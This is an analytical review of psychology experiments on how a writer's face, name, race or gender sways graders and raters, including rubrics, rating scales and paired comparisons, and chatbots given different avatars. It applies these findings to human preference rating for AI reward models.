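In Kaplan's (1978) first experiment, men and women judged an essay with a photograph of an attractive or unattractive female author. The men rated the attractive author as significantly more talented than the unattractive one, while the women rated her as less talented, though their difference was small enough to be chance. In a second experiment the authors were men, and attractiveness did not seem to help them.

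Talent is a competence rating, so the men in the first experiment apparently did judge the writer's ability differently. If Kaplan was right about the women, a group of preference raters with equal numbers of men and women might show almost no bias on average, while a mostly male group would favour the attractive woman and pass that preference on to the reward model.

Edwards (1979) got a different result from a larger sample in a master's thesis, *The Effects of Physical Attractiveness and Sex-Role Stereotyping on Peer Performance Evaluations*. In the study, 216 women and 72 men each read one essay on a masculine, feminine or neutral topic, supposedly written by a male or female first-year student. The essay came with an attractive photograph, an unattractive one or none. Attractiveness improved some of the evaluations for writers of both sexes. It helped men on every kind of topic, and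 helped women more on neutral and feminine topics than on masculine ones.

The word "some" weakens the finding, because Edwards analysed six measures of performance and so had six chances to find an effect. Each of the 18 combinations of writer, topic and photograph also had only 16 graders. Still, three-quarters of the graders were women, so a bias only in men judging women would have been hard to detect. Kaplan found no effect for male writers, but a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. On balance, attractiveness probably helps writers of both sexes a little, and it may help women more when men do the grading.

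Edwards also found that attractiveness changed how graders explained a writer's failure to do better. Attractiveness might therefore influence graders more when an essay is poor, as it seems to matter more when an employee's record is mediocre.

### Changing only the writer's name

Other researchers left out the photograph and changed only the name. In the classic study, by Goldberg (1968), women read identical articles attributed to "John T. McKay" or "Joan T. McKay" and tended to rate John's more favourably. For years people cited the study as evidence that even women undervalue women's work.

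Goldberg's finding has not held up well. In *Joan McKay Versus John McKay* (1989), the psychologist Janet Swim and her colleagues pooled the experiments that used his design and found a negligible average difference between the ratings of men and women. The difference stayed negligible after they accounted for the participants' sex and the year of publication, so the finding's poor record is not just because earlier participants were more sexist.

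The results differed between experiments by more than chance would explain, so an average near zero could hide real biases in both directions, as it did in the hiring audits. Experiments on student work also suggest this, since some found bias against female students and others against male students. Edwards expected evaluations to depend on whether the writer's sex matched the topic, which is the obvious explanation for these differences, but found no significant effect.

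The average may also be small because evaluators ignore gender when they have better information. A reader who has just finished an article learns little about its quality from the author's name. If this explanation is right, evaluators should rely more on gender when other information is poor. *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* tested this by giving people less revealing information about a person's abilities and traits. In its first study, they did not rely more on gender as a result. This is some evidence against the view that evaluators use stereotypes mainly to fill gaps in what they know, although it concerns gender and may not apply to looks.

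Race can affect ratings where gender does not, and not always in the expected direction. PsyPost's *Study finds White evaluators favor Black applicants when assessing diversity statements* describes an experiment with almost the same design as Landy and Sigall's. Participants read a diversity statement, a short text about how an applicant would contribute to inclusion, next to a picture of a Black or White applicant. The statements differed only in the applicant's race and in whether the text mentioned it. White evaluators favoured the Black applicants.

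That may be reasonable, because an applicant's own experience could make the same promises more credible. The participants were also judging the applicant's motives and likely contribution, not how well the statement was written. Neither reason would justify letting the same cue affect the grade of an essay on photosynthesis.

### How large the effect is across grading experiments

Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, pooled 20 experiments in which 1,935 graders scored student work after learning something irrelevant about the student, such as race, unattractive appearance, educational difficulties or poor earlier work. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, almost the same as the hiring average for attractiveness. No type of information had a significantly larger effect than the others, and the effect did not differ significantly between primary school and university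 work.

The effect of 0.36 is probably the best single estimate for text with a cue attached, though it combines appearance with other cues, such as a student's poor earlier work, which is at least some evidence about ability. With an effect of this size, a grader who saw favourable information would, about 60% of the time, give a higher score than a grader who saw unfavourable information. That is equivalent to an Elo lead of about 70 points.

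*Expectations, Impressions, and Judgments of Physically Attractive Students* (1992), a review of research in schools, found that teachers usually judged good-looking students more favourably on intelligence, academic potential, grades and social skills. Ratings of a student are a less strict test of appearance bias than grades for a fixed text, because they leave the teacher more room to guess.

### Reasons to doubt the essay experiments

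Landy and Sigall's effect is too large to accept as an accurate estimate. If the standard deviation was again 1.5 points, the average gap between the attractive and unattractive writers was about 1.1 standard deviations, three times the average in hiring experiments. With only 20 men per photograph, a difference must be at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so an experiment this small will exaggerate any modest effect it detects.

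Another experiment from the same year also makes the size of the effect look suspicious. Hill (1974), in *Cultural stereotypes and discrimination in impression formation*, asked 80 students to predict, without seeing any work, how well a person in a photograph would do on two tasks that involved finding hidden figures. They expected attractive people to do better, but only by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, or about 8% of its range. Landy and Sigall's average gap was about 21% of their scale's range. It would be strange if a face mattered more to people who could see the finished work than to people who had only a description of the task. The two experiments used different faces and tasks, so this is not proof, but the simplest explanation is that the essay result is inflated.

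Another problem is that much of this research compares people who naturally differ in attractiveness, as Vincent (2008) points out in *An Attempt to Experimentally Demonstrate the Attractiveness Bias*. These people also differ in expression, grooming, apparent age and other facial features. If an experiment uses one attractive photograph and one unattractive one, the graders may be reacting to one of these other differences. Adding graders would not fix this, because they would all see the same two photographs. Vincent tried to change the attractiveness of the same faces by showing them repeatedly, since people tend to like what they have seen before. The beauty-filter research alters the same faces with software, and it is a better model for new experiments on text.

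The age of the evidence also matters, because students in 2026 have heard far more about unconscious bias than students in 1974 had. In *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025) showed 302 undergraduates a written case of academic misconduct next to a photograph of an attractive or unattractive student. The photograph had no detectable effect on their judgements of the student's guilt, the seriousness of the offence or the fair punishment. If half the participants saw each kind of photograph, an experiment of this size would detect an effect of 0.36 standard deviations nearly nine times in ten, so the result deserves some weight.

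A second study, in which 42 psychology researchers judged a colleague's dubious data analysis, also found no effect. It was too small to tell us much, because it had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Grading an essay differs from judging misconduct, and the bias clearly persists in some settings. Lawson (2026), in *‘Beauty bias’ strongly shapes who we view as leaders*, reports a meta-analysis of 65 studies that found attractiveness had a surprisingly strong effect on who seemed like a leader. Psychologists still regard the basic link between looks and trait ratings as solid enough that Chartier and Sharpe chose it for a new replication in *Extremely Replicable Phenomena in Social Psychology*. Both papers concern judgments of people, however. The evidence that a writer's face changes the grade for a piece of writing is much more limited, and most of it comes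 from American students in the 1970s.

### What to expect when a text response carries a face or name

The grading average suggests that raters would choose a text response shown with an attractive face over an equally good one shown with an unattractive face about 60% of the time. Cutting the effect by a third, the same rough allowance for publication bias as in the hiring evidence, lowers this to about 57%. An attractive face should give less of an advantage over a response with no face, if Landy and Sigall were right that most of the gap is a penalty for unattractive faces.

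The effect should be largest for weak responses, but this prediction is tentative because it rests mainly on one experiment with ten people per group.

A name that indicates only gender should make almost no difference on average, though it might on particular topics. The effect of a name or face that indicates race is harder to predict, and its direction may depend on what the text is about.

A writer's face can also influence readers who aren't grading the text. *Online Reviews Written by Attractive People Carry More Weight*, from Business Communication and Character, describes an experiment in which researchers at Cornell and Penn State swapped the reviewers' photographs on online reviews. Readers thought better of the brand when the reviewer was attractive. A preference rater who can't check an answer might be persuaded in much the same way and mark it as correct.

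All of these predictions assume that the rater connects the face with whoever wrote the text. The students in the essay experiments had good reason to, because the researchers told them the photograph showed the writer. A preference rater usually knows that a model wrote the response and a designer picked the portrait, which ought to weaken the effect, perhaps by a lot.

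## Rubrics, rating scales and side-by-side comparison in human grading

In most of the essay experiments, graders decided for themselves what made an essay good. Schools often give graders a rubric instead, a written list of criteria with defined levels. If a rubric can stop a writer's identity from affecting the grade, something similar might work for preference raters, and it would be much easier than finding raters without stereotypes.

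### A story about Dashawn or Connor

The best-known evidence for rubrics comes from Quinn (2020), *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*. In an online survey, 1,549 US teachers each read one of two versions of a short story in a child's handwriting, presented as the work of a second-grade boy, about seven years old, describing his weekend. The versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one, suggesting a Black family, and Connor in the other, suggesting a white one.

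Each teacher rated the story twice. The first scale had seven points, from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what any of them meant. The second was a rubric that covered only how well the writer recounts an event, with four levels ranging from failing to recount an event to recounting it with plenty of elaboration.

Quinn also described the experiment in the magazine Education Next (2021). The article gives the share of teachers who rated the story at grade level or above on the first scale, and the share who said it recounted an event "with some detail" or better on the second.

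| Teachers | Scale | "Dashawn" version | "Connor" version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Grade level | 30.6% | 35.3% | 4.7 |
| All | Rubric | 36.4% | 37.0% | 0.6 |
| White | Grade level | 30.1% | 38.1% | 8.0 |
| White | Rubric | 36.5% | 37.1% | 0.6 |
| Female | Grade level | 32.1% | 39.4% | 7.3 |
| Female | Rubric | 33.1% | 36.1% | 3.0 |

All three gaps were statistically significant on the grade-level scale, but none were on the rubric. Teachers of color and male teachers showed no significant bias on either scale. The rubric gap among female teachers was still 3 points, so the claim that the rubric removed the bias is better supported for white teachers than for female teachers.

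The 4.7-point gap is small, about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly a third of the average effect in Malouff and Thorsteinsson's grading experiments. If a cue had the same effect on preference raters, the favoured response would win about 54% of comparisons with an equally good one, a lead of around 25 Elo points. But the cue in this experiment was also slight, only the name of the writer's brother.

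The results for separate groups of teachers are less certain than the overall result. Quinn calls them exploratory, and some look odd. The largest gap, 13 points, was among teachers at schools where no racial or ethnic group had a clear majority, while there was no significant gap at mostly white schools. Someone who checks many groups will find a few large gaps by chance. If the results by race and gender are real, though, the average bias among US teachers is probably larger than 4.7 points, because Quinn's sample was less white and less female than the profession, according to The Hechinger Report. The average bias among preference raters could likewise change with the mix of people a company recruits.

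Quinn expected the bias to be larger among teachers with stronger racial attitudes. The survey measured these attitudes with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words and faces into categories. On average, teachers associated competence more readily with white students than with Black students, by 0.41 standard deviations. Teachers also rated how warmly they felt toward each group, and the difference in warmth was small and not significant. Neither measure was detectably related to the grading gap.

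Only 675 teachers, less than half the sample, completed the implicit test properly. The full sample was barely large enough to detect the gap in grades, so this smaller group had little chance of showing that the gap varied between teachers. Attitudes may still matter, but this experiment provides no support for using such a test to screen preference raters.

### Whether the rubric removed the bias

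The results in the table are consistent with the rubric having worked, but they do not prove it. A significant gap on one scale and a nonsignificant gap on another do not show that the scales differ. That requires a test of the difference between the two gaps, and Education Next reports only a test of each gap.

A rough calculation suggests that the difference between the two gaps is uncertain. With about 775 teachers per version, each gap has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the gap on the grade-level scale is only just significant, and a true gap of 5 points on the rubric would be compatible with the data. The 4.1-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 3.4 points if each teacher's two ratings were unrelated, and 2.4 if they had a correlation of 0.5. It is significant only if the correlation was above roughly 0.6. This calculation ignores Quinn's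 adjustments for teachers' backgrounds, which may have made the estimates a little more precise.

Another problem is that every teacher used the grade-level scale first and the rubric second, on a separate screen, and could not go back. This kept the rubric's criteria from influencing the first rating, but it also mixed the rubric's effect with the effect of rating a second time. Teachers who wanted to seem consistent might have repeated a low rating, which would make the rubric look less effective than it is. Others might have paid more attention the second time and relied less on the name, which would make it look more effective. Giving half the teachers only the rubric would have separated the two effects.

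The two scales also had different numbers of points, which Quinn says may have affected the amount of bias detected. More importantly, teachers used them to judge different things. A teacher has to imagine what a typical second-grader writes to decide whether a story is at grade level, but only has to read the story to decide whether it recounts an event with some detail. The story was also brief, so there can't have been much detail to disagree about.

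That may be why the rubric worked, if it did, but it did so by leaving out spelling, grammar and creativity. A company could make ratings of AI outputs fairer in the same way, by asking raters only whether a response contains certain facts, but it wouldn't learn whether the response was clear or pleasant to read.

The conditions were also easier than in most rating work, because teachers had one simple task and no time limit. They weren't trained to use the rubric, and Quinn notes that earlier research found rubrics don't make grading more reliable without such training.

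### A good reputation still helps under a rubric

A grader may know more about a writer than their race. In *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance in Standards-Based Grading*, Reibel (2022) gave 219 white educators the same essay by a real high-school student, under the name Jake or Jamal. A third saw only the name. The rest also saw a short profile that described the student's earlier work positively or negatively. Everyone used the same rubric, which asked for an overall score from 1 to 4 and yes-or-no judgments on the essay's thesis, evidence and sophistication.

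The essay averaged 2.65 under the name Jake and 2.60 under the name Jamal, a difference that chance could easily explain. The profile mattered much more. The essay averaged 2.93 with a positive profile, 2.52 with only a name and 2.43 with a negative profile.

The result on race adds less to Quinn's finding than it seems to. An experiment of this size would detect a gap of 0.13 standard deviations less than one time in five, so it would probably have missed the bias that Quinn found on the vague scale. And because all the educators used the rubric, the experiment can't show whether they would have been biased without it.

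The result on reputation is more convincing. The gap between the positive and negative profiles was about 0.65 standard deviations, larger than the average effect in grading experiments, even though graders used a four-level rubric that teachers at an actual school had developed. Most of the gap came from the positive profile raising scores. In Landy and Sigall's experiment, most of the gap came from a penalty for the unattractive writer, so it is hard to say in general whether cues mostly raise scores or mostly lower them.

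The educators had some reason to consider a student's record, since it is some evidence of ability, but it is no evidence about the quality of an essay they already have in front of them. Preference raters would be in the same position if they knew that one answer came from a famous model, which is a good reason to hide models' names during rating.

On the three yes-or-no criteria, a positive profile multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 3.5 for sophistication, 2.0 for evidence and 1.8 for thesis, compared with a negative profile. Sophistication is the hardest of the three to define, so the order fits the idea that reputation matters most when a criterion is vague. With so few educators, though, the order could be due to chance, and the effect on thesis was only marginally significant. Putting "sophistication" in a rubric doesn't make it a clear criterion, and AI companies might have the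 same trouble with "helpfulness".

Reibel also asked for written feedback to the student and sorted it by how it explained the performance. Luck or circumstances were the explanation in 20% of the comments for Jake and 10% of those for Jamal, while fixed ability was the explanation in 14% for Jake and 20% for Jamal. Reibel acknowledges that the sorting was subjective, and the numbers are small. But the differences raise the possibility that a rubric keeps a stereotype out of the score while leaving it in the explanation. Some AI companies collect written explanations along with ratings, so they would need to check both for stereotypes.

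### Deciding what matters after seeing the candidate

A vague scale leaves room for stereotypes to affect grades. The grade-level scale did not specify which qualities to consider or how much of each was enough. Teachers could focus on spelling or on imagination, and they could decide for themselves what "slightly below grade level" meant. A teacher who expects less of a Black student can make both choices in ways that lower his grade, even after reading his story accurately.

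In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) studied the first kind of vagueness. In one experiment, people considered applicants for police chief. Some were streetwise but had little education, and others were well educated but had little street experience. The researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set of strengths.

Participants changed their view of what the job required to suit the male applicant, though they did not see him and the female applicant as having different strengths and weaknesses. If the man was streetwise, they thought a police chief needed to be streetwise, and if he was educated, they thought education mattered more. They could then prefer the man while believing they had picked the applicant with the right qualifications.

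This kind of bias would be very hard to spot in preference ratings. Suppose the assistant with the more appealing portrait gives a thorough response and the other gives a brief one. A rater picks the thorough response and explains that thoroughness matters most. On the next prompt, the appealing assistant gives the brief response, and the same rater picks it, explaining that the other one is too long. Both explanations are reasonable, so someone would notice the bias only by looking at many of the rater's choices together or by swapping the portraits.

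In another experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This is stronger evidence than Quinn's about why committing to criteria in advance helps, because the researchers varied when participants committed to them.

A rubric that only lists criteria is not enough if raters can still decide how much each one counts. A form that asks for scores on accuracy, clarity and tone, followed by an overall preference, lets the rater give clarity more weight whenever the favoured response is clear. To prevent this, the company could set the weights in advance and calculate the overall score itself. Rohner and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which participants who first rated applicants' qualifications still favoured attractive applicants, perhaps partly because they hadn't committed to a rule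 for using those ratings.

Fixed weights are harder to apply to AI prompts, though, because prompts vary much more than job applications for one post, and the criteria for a poem are useless for a tax question. Raters could instead read the prompt and write down what a good answer needs before they see any responses. This might reduce the influence of a cue in a response, such as a portrait or a dialect. It would not reduce the influence of a user's self-description, because raters would read that in the prompt before choosing the criteria.

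### Judging one candidate at a time or two together

Preference raters usually compare responses, while Quinn's and Reibel's graders each saw only one piece of work. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) tested whether comparison itself changes a stereotype's influence.

Students first did one of two tasks, adding up two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. A total of 554 students played employers, and 80 of them also did one of the tasks. Each employer learned a candidate's gender and first-round score, along with the average score of 10. The employer could hire the candidate or take someone at random from the pool, and earned a dollar for every correct answer the hired person had given in the second round. Men and women did about equally well on both tasks, so an employer had no good reason to consider gender.

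Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored either 10 or 9. Others saw a man and a woman together, one with a 10 and the other with a 9.

Employers who saw one candidate relied on the stereotype that men are better with numbers and women with words. They chose 66% of the candidates whom the stereotype favoured. Employers who saw two candidates chose the person the stereotype favoured 32% of the time and the other person 31% of the time, with the rest going back to the pool. In the arithmetic task, the preference reversed completely:

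| Candidate for the arithmetic task | Chosen when seen alone | Chosen when seen with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because employers had two options in one condition and three in the other, but that difference can't explain why the order reversed. Overall, about 51% of employers who saw a below-average candidate alone chose that person, compared with about 8% of those who also saw a better candidate.

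When Bohnet and colleagues tested both effects of comparison in the same statistical model, the greater use of scores remained significant but the smaller use of gender did not. There is therefore stronger evidence that comparison makes people pay attention to performance than that it makes them rely less on gender.

They ran a further experiment that is even more closely related to AI ratings. Each of 110 employers saw one average candidate, but this time they learned the score that would determine their own pay, so they had nothing left to predict. The gender bias vanished. For arithmetic, 35% of employers shown a man chose him, and 41% of those shown a woman chose her. For the word puzzle, the figures were 55% and 56%. The employers had apparently been using gender to guess at performance rather than acting on a preference for hiring men for arithmetic.

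A preference rater also sees the finished work, so this result supports the idea that a cue will matter less for ratings of AI outputs than for hiring. But the employers saw a number that measured exactly how good the work was, and a rater comparing two explanations of a contract clause has no such number. If the rater can't tell which explanation is right, the situation is closer to the main experiment, which still involved some guessing.

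### Why comparison might help

Bohnet and colleagues give two possible reasons for their result. The first is that comparison makes people reason more carefully, partly because a number is easier to interpret next to another number. They cite a study in which people paid more for a small portion of ice cream in an overfilled cup than for a larger portion in a huge, half-empty one, but only when they saw one portion at a time. In another study they cite, brand names mattered more, and price and features less, when people judged products separately. A face or name attached to an AI assistant is a bit like a brand, so side-by-side comparison might reduce its influence too.

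The second reason is that the other candidate provides information. A woman with a 10 beside a man with a 9 is a small piece of evidence against the belief that men are better at arithmetic. In the paper's model, an employer predicts a candidate's next score by combining the candidate's last score, x, with a belief about the average for that candidate's gender, θ:

expected score = αx + (1 − α)θ

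Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the employer trusts the individual record. Suppose an employer believes that women average 9.5. A woman who scored 10 then has an expected score between 9.5 and 10, which is below the 10 expected from a random draw, so the employer passes her over. An employer who follows this model would choose her when she appears beside the man only if that one pair of scores reversed the stereotype, leading the employer to believe that women average more than 10. Individual scores in this task varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 3, so only someone with a very weak stereotype would change their mind after seeing one pair.

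The first reason therefore seems more likely to explain most of the effect. If so, comparison should help in preference ratings when the difference in quality is easy to see, but may not help otherwise.

### When comparison might not help

Bohnet and colleagues' experiment never paired a man and a woman with equal scores. This is a serious gap for applying the result to AI, because a cue is most likely to change the outcome when two responses are about equally good.

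The hiring evidence gives reason to worry that appearance influences side-by-side comparisons of equally good options. In Hosoda and colleagues' meta-analysis, attractiveness seemed to matter more when evaluators saw several candidates, and the large shifts that Ni and Zayas found came from side-by-side choices.

These findings are easy to reconcile with Bohnet and colleagues' result if comparison draws attention to whatever visibly differs. People would then use scores when the scores differ, but would have little to use besides faces when the records are equal. For paired AI outputs, a cue should have little effect when one response contains an obvious mistake and more effect when both look fine, including when one is much better in ways the rater can't see.

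Letting raters declare a tie might help. About 37% of the employers who saw two candidates went back to the pool, which shows that many people will decline to choose when they can. A rater who thinks two options are equal but must pick a winner could use a portrait to decide.

### Ten points, six points or a thumb

A rating scale with fewer levels might leave less room for bias. Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) tested this in *Scaling Down Inequality*, using data from a large North American university that had changed its teaching evaluations from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. Women had received lower ratings than men in the most male-dominated fields, and the shorter scale substantially reduced the gap. Rivera and Tilcsik found a similar result in an experiment where students read an identical lecture transcript, with the instructor's gender and the length of the scale varied at random.

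Their explanation concerns what the numbers mean as well as how many there are. A ten out of ten suggests brilliance, which people tend to associate with men, while a six out of six just means the top of the scale. This makes the difference in length between Quinn's two scales more worrying, because going from seven points to four might have reduced the gap even without better criteria. It also suggests that companies should be careful about putting labels such as "exceptional" at the top of a rating scale for AI responses.

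A home services platform replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and two colleagues studied the change in a 2025 *Nature* paper, which Rice Business summarises in *Thumbs Up*. Their data covered 100,759 jobs in the US and Canada and nearly 70,000 customer ratings.

Under the star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. White workers were also between 3 and 4 percentage points more likely to get five stars. These differences were small, but the platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. After the platform switched to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down system, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income. Rice Business reports that 95.9% of white workers' ratings and 95.4% of non-white workers' ratings were positive under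 the new system.

The platform made the switch without warning, so customers could not prepare for it. But the study compared ratings before and after the switch, and something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers therefore also ran online experiments in which people rated identical work by white or non-white workers. Their summary, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, reports that participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower star ratings, and that such beliefs had less influence on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

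In one condition, participants kept the five-star scale but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Among people with stronger racist beliefs, this also raised the ratings of non-white workers. A clearer question may therefore matter as much as the number of rating options, which fits with Quinn's result.

### Why a thumb is not like a paired choice

A choice between two responses is also binary, so one might expect it to have the same advantage as a thumb. It probably doesn't.

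A customer with a slight bias might give a white plumber five stars and an equally good Black plumber four. With a choice of only thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the customer would give both a thumbs-up, because both did well above what that rating requires. The customer may be just as biased as before, but the ratings no longer show it. In a paired comparison, the rater has to choose between two similarly good responses, so a slight bias is enough to change the choice.

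The logistic formula behind the usual reward model shows how large this difference is. In the earlier example, a cue worth 0.20 in log-odds turned an even split into 55–45. If 95% of raters would already give the response a thumbs-up, the same cue raises that share to only about 95.9%. The same 0.20 shift therefore changes the result by five percentage points in the first case and by less than one in the second.

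This also affects how to read the result from the platform. About 85% of customers gave five stars, so a gap of 3 to 4 percentage points is roughly 0.3 in log-odds. A gap between 95.9% and 95.4% is about 0.1. On this measure, the bias shrank by more than half but may not have disappeared. The distinction hardly matters for workers' pay, which depended on the ratings themselves. It could matter for a reward model, which is trained to estimate small differences in log-odds.

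A company could avoid the problem by training on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons, but if nearly every response gets a thumbs-up, the ratings contain very little information about which response is better. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggests a compromise in which raters answer several well-defined yes-or-no questions and the answers are combined. The researchers studied only male workers and say others should try to replicate the result. The approach seems sensible for AI outputs, but the questions do need to be well defined, because Reibel's educators were also answering yes or no when they let a student's reputation influence their judgment of sophistication.

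### Pairs in which only one response has a cue

The cue is also easier to notice in many AI comparisons than it was in these experiments. Quinn's teachers saw either Dashawn or Connor, so they could not tell that the experiment was about the name. Bohnet and colleagues' employers sometimes saw a man and a woman together, but the researchers listed each candidate's gender among other details to make it less noticeable. In an AI comparison, one response might be in African American English and the other in standard English, or only one assistant might have a face, and that difference is one of the first things a rater will notice.

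Side-by-side comparison could increase the effect of a dialect or face on ratings. If both responses give the same advice, the dialect or face may be the only obvious difference between them, and a rater who has to choose may use it without meaning to.

It could also make the effect smaller or reverse it. A rater who notices the cue may guess that someone is testing for prejudice and favour the response they would otherwise have marked down. Quinn avoided stating the student's race openly because doing so might have made teachers suspicious, and the pledge in Rohner and colleagues' experiment made participants overcorrect. Raters doing ordinary paid work probably have less reason to be suspicious than study participants. An experiment that finds no bias in such pairs might therefore miss a bias that exists in real rating data.

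To test how side-by-side comparison changes a cue's effect, researchers could have some raters score each response alone, with or without the cue, and have others compare the two versions directly. If the cue changed single scores by 0.13 standard deviations, as the brother's name did on Quinn's vague scale, the version it favored should win about 54% of direct comparisons. A much higher win rate would mean that the pairing had amplified the cue, and one below 50% would suggest that raters had noticed the cue and overcorrected. Researchers would need about 1,200 independent comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing 54% from an even split, which is a lot for a psychology experiment but very few for a company that collects preference data.

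## Identical chatbots shown with different faces

A company can give the same model any face, so researchers can repeat the résumé experiments with chatbots in place of candidates. They change a chatbot's face but not its behaviour, then ask people what they think of the chatbot. These experiments resemble preference rating more closely than the hiring studies do, because participants usually know they are judging an AI.

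### An AI manager in words or with a face

Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,505 participants in total. In an online game, participants had to pick a robber out of five similar cartoon characters, first alone and then in a team of three. An "AI manager" then supposedly assessed everyone's performance and chose the best player, who got a £0.50 bonus, but the choice was actually random. Afterwards participants rated the manager from 0 to 10 on competence, trustworthiness, fairness, suitability as a leader and as a teammate, and their own willingness to work with it again.

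In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager. One version said it was confident and strong at solving problems, while the other said it sometimes struggled with complex problems and tended to give in when others opposed its ideas. The descriptions called the manager "she" or "he", or avoided pronouns, and gave no other sign of gender.

In the second experiment, 1,348 other people saw a face without a description. Han and colleagues made the faces by reverse correlation, a method for turning people's mental image of a type of person into a picture. It adds random visual noise to copies of a single face, so that each looks slightly different. A group of 152 people looked at pairs of these copies and picked whichever looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman. Averaging the chosen copies cancels most of the noise and leaves the features that influenced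 people's choices.

The set included a male and a female face at each of two levels of apparent competence, and blending the male and female faces produced gender-ambiguous ones. Another 226 people rated the faces meant to look competent as more competent, by 1.9 points for the male faces and 0.9 for the female ones.

The table shows partial eta-squared, the share of variation in competence ratings that each factor explained after setting aside the effects of the other factors.

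| What differed between participants | Text experiment | Face experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they got the bonus | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| High or low competence of the manager | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Gender of the manager | Not significant | 0.9% |

With text, gender had no significant effect on any of the six ratings. The description of the manager's competence affected four of them, with the largest effect on suitability as a leader (1.4%), but did not affect fairness or trust. Among people who did not get the bonus, the description affected all six.

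When the managers had faces, participants rated feminine-looking ones as more competent and more trustworthy than masculine-looking ones. The gap in competence was about 0.2 standard deviations by a rough conversion. It was larger among participants who got the bonus. In that group, the manager's gender explained 2.0% of the variation in competence ratings and 2.1% in trust ratings, or gaps of about 0.3 standard deviations. The manager's gender had no significant overall effect on the other four ratings.

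Getting the bonus affected ratings of the manager much more than the manager's face did. It raised competence ratings by about half a standard deviation, even though the manager had only announced a random result. The evidence on flattery suggests that pleasing answers similarly influence preference raters' judgments of AI models.

### Weak points in the face experiment

Participants disagreed about which faces looked masculine or feminine, so Han and colleagues sorted the faces by each participant's own impression instead of by assigned face. That seems reasonable, but it gives up the main advantage of an experiment, because the impressions weren't randomly assigned. Participants also reported them after learning whether they had won. Nisbett and Wilson's students judged an instructor's looks differently depending on how much they liked him, and a participant who liked the manager might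 similarly have seen its face as softer and more feminine. The rating would then have influenced the perceived gender, rather than the reverse.

The wording of the questions also changed between the experiments. In the text experiment, participants rated how competent the manager's evaluation was. In the face experiment, they rated how competent the manager "appears" while its picture was on the screen, which probably encouraged them to judge the face. The trust question asked about the manager's evaluation both times, so this objection applies less to the trust result.

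It is also unclear whether gender matters only when people can see it. The text experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a factor that explained about 1.4% of the variation, but gender explained only 0.9% in the face experiment, so the text experiment could have missed a pronoun effect as large as the effect of a face.

The same caution applies to the finding that gender mattered mainly after good news. No interaction was significant in the overall analysis, so the data don't establish that gender mattered more to winners than to losers. Among losers, the effect of gender on competence ratings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

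Among winners, feminine faces had an advantage only when the manager was meant to look highly competent. The images may explain this. The low-competence faces were blurrier, and the "male" one didn't look very masculine. It was only 2.3 points less feminine than the female one, compared with 4.4 points for the high-competence pair, so there was less of a gender difference to react to.

Still, the result was the opposite of the bias against female managers that Han and colleagues had expected. They expected it partly because Cui and Yasseri had found in 2025, using the same kind of game, that people judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones after bad news. If one research group can get opposite results from such similar experiments, it is hard to predict from a stereotype how a new face will affect a new task.

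### The sales bot with a Black avatar

An experiment on race, reported in *I'm Only Human?* (Davis, Olsen and colleagues, 2023), produced a more surprising reversal. Participants first answered questions about racial stereotypes, and their answers followed the usual pattern, with Black people seen as less competent than white or Asian people. Each participant then negotiated the price of a stay in New York City with a chatbot whose cartoon avatar looked Black, Asian or white. According to GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023), the bots worked identically and the avatars differed only in colour scheme.

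Participants rated the Black bot highest on competence, warmth and "humanness", and those who interacted with it were more satisfied. Using one design in three colour schemes was a good choice because it avoids most of the differences in expression and grooming between photographs of different people.

The researchers explain the result by expectancy violation, the idea that people react strongly when someone differs from what they expected, but two of them describe it differently. In University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions*, Davis says that people expected little of the Black bot and were impressed when it did well. In Gies College of Business' *Gies research reveals AI chatbots influence racial stereotypes* (2023), Tiffany White puts more weight on how unfamiliar Black avatars were to people.

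These accounts make different predictions. If the bonus depends on the bot exceeding low expectations, a Black bot that negotiates badly should get none. If novelty alone produces the bonus, it should shrink as Black avatars become common, and preference raters who saw the same avatar all day would probably stop reacting to it within a week.

The bot represented the owner of a rental property. Vanessa Perry and Olsen suggest that participants who thought Black people were less likely to own property might also have been surprised to see a Black bot in that role, and so particularly impressed. That effect would not carry over to an assistant that writes code.

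All of these explanations came after the results. Perry told GW Today that the team had predicted the opposite, based on research about people. Expectancy violation is plausible, but it can explain a result in either direction unless researchers say beforehand what people expect and how well the bot will perform.

There are at least three rival explanations. First, the questions about stereotypes may have affected the ratings. Someone who has just answered questions about the competence of racial groups and then meets a Black avatar can probably guess what the study is about. The pledge in Rohner and colleagues' hiring experiment reversed a bias in competence ratings, and the stereotype questions could have had a similar effect.

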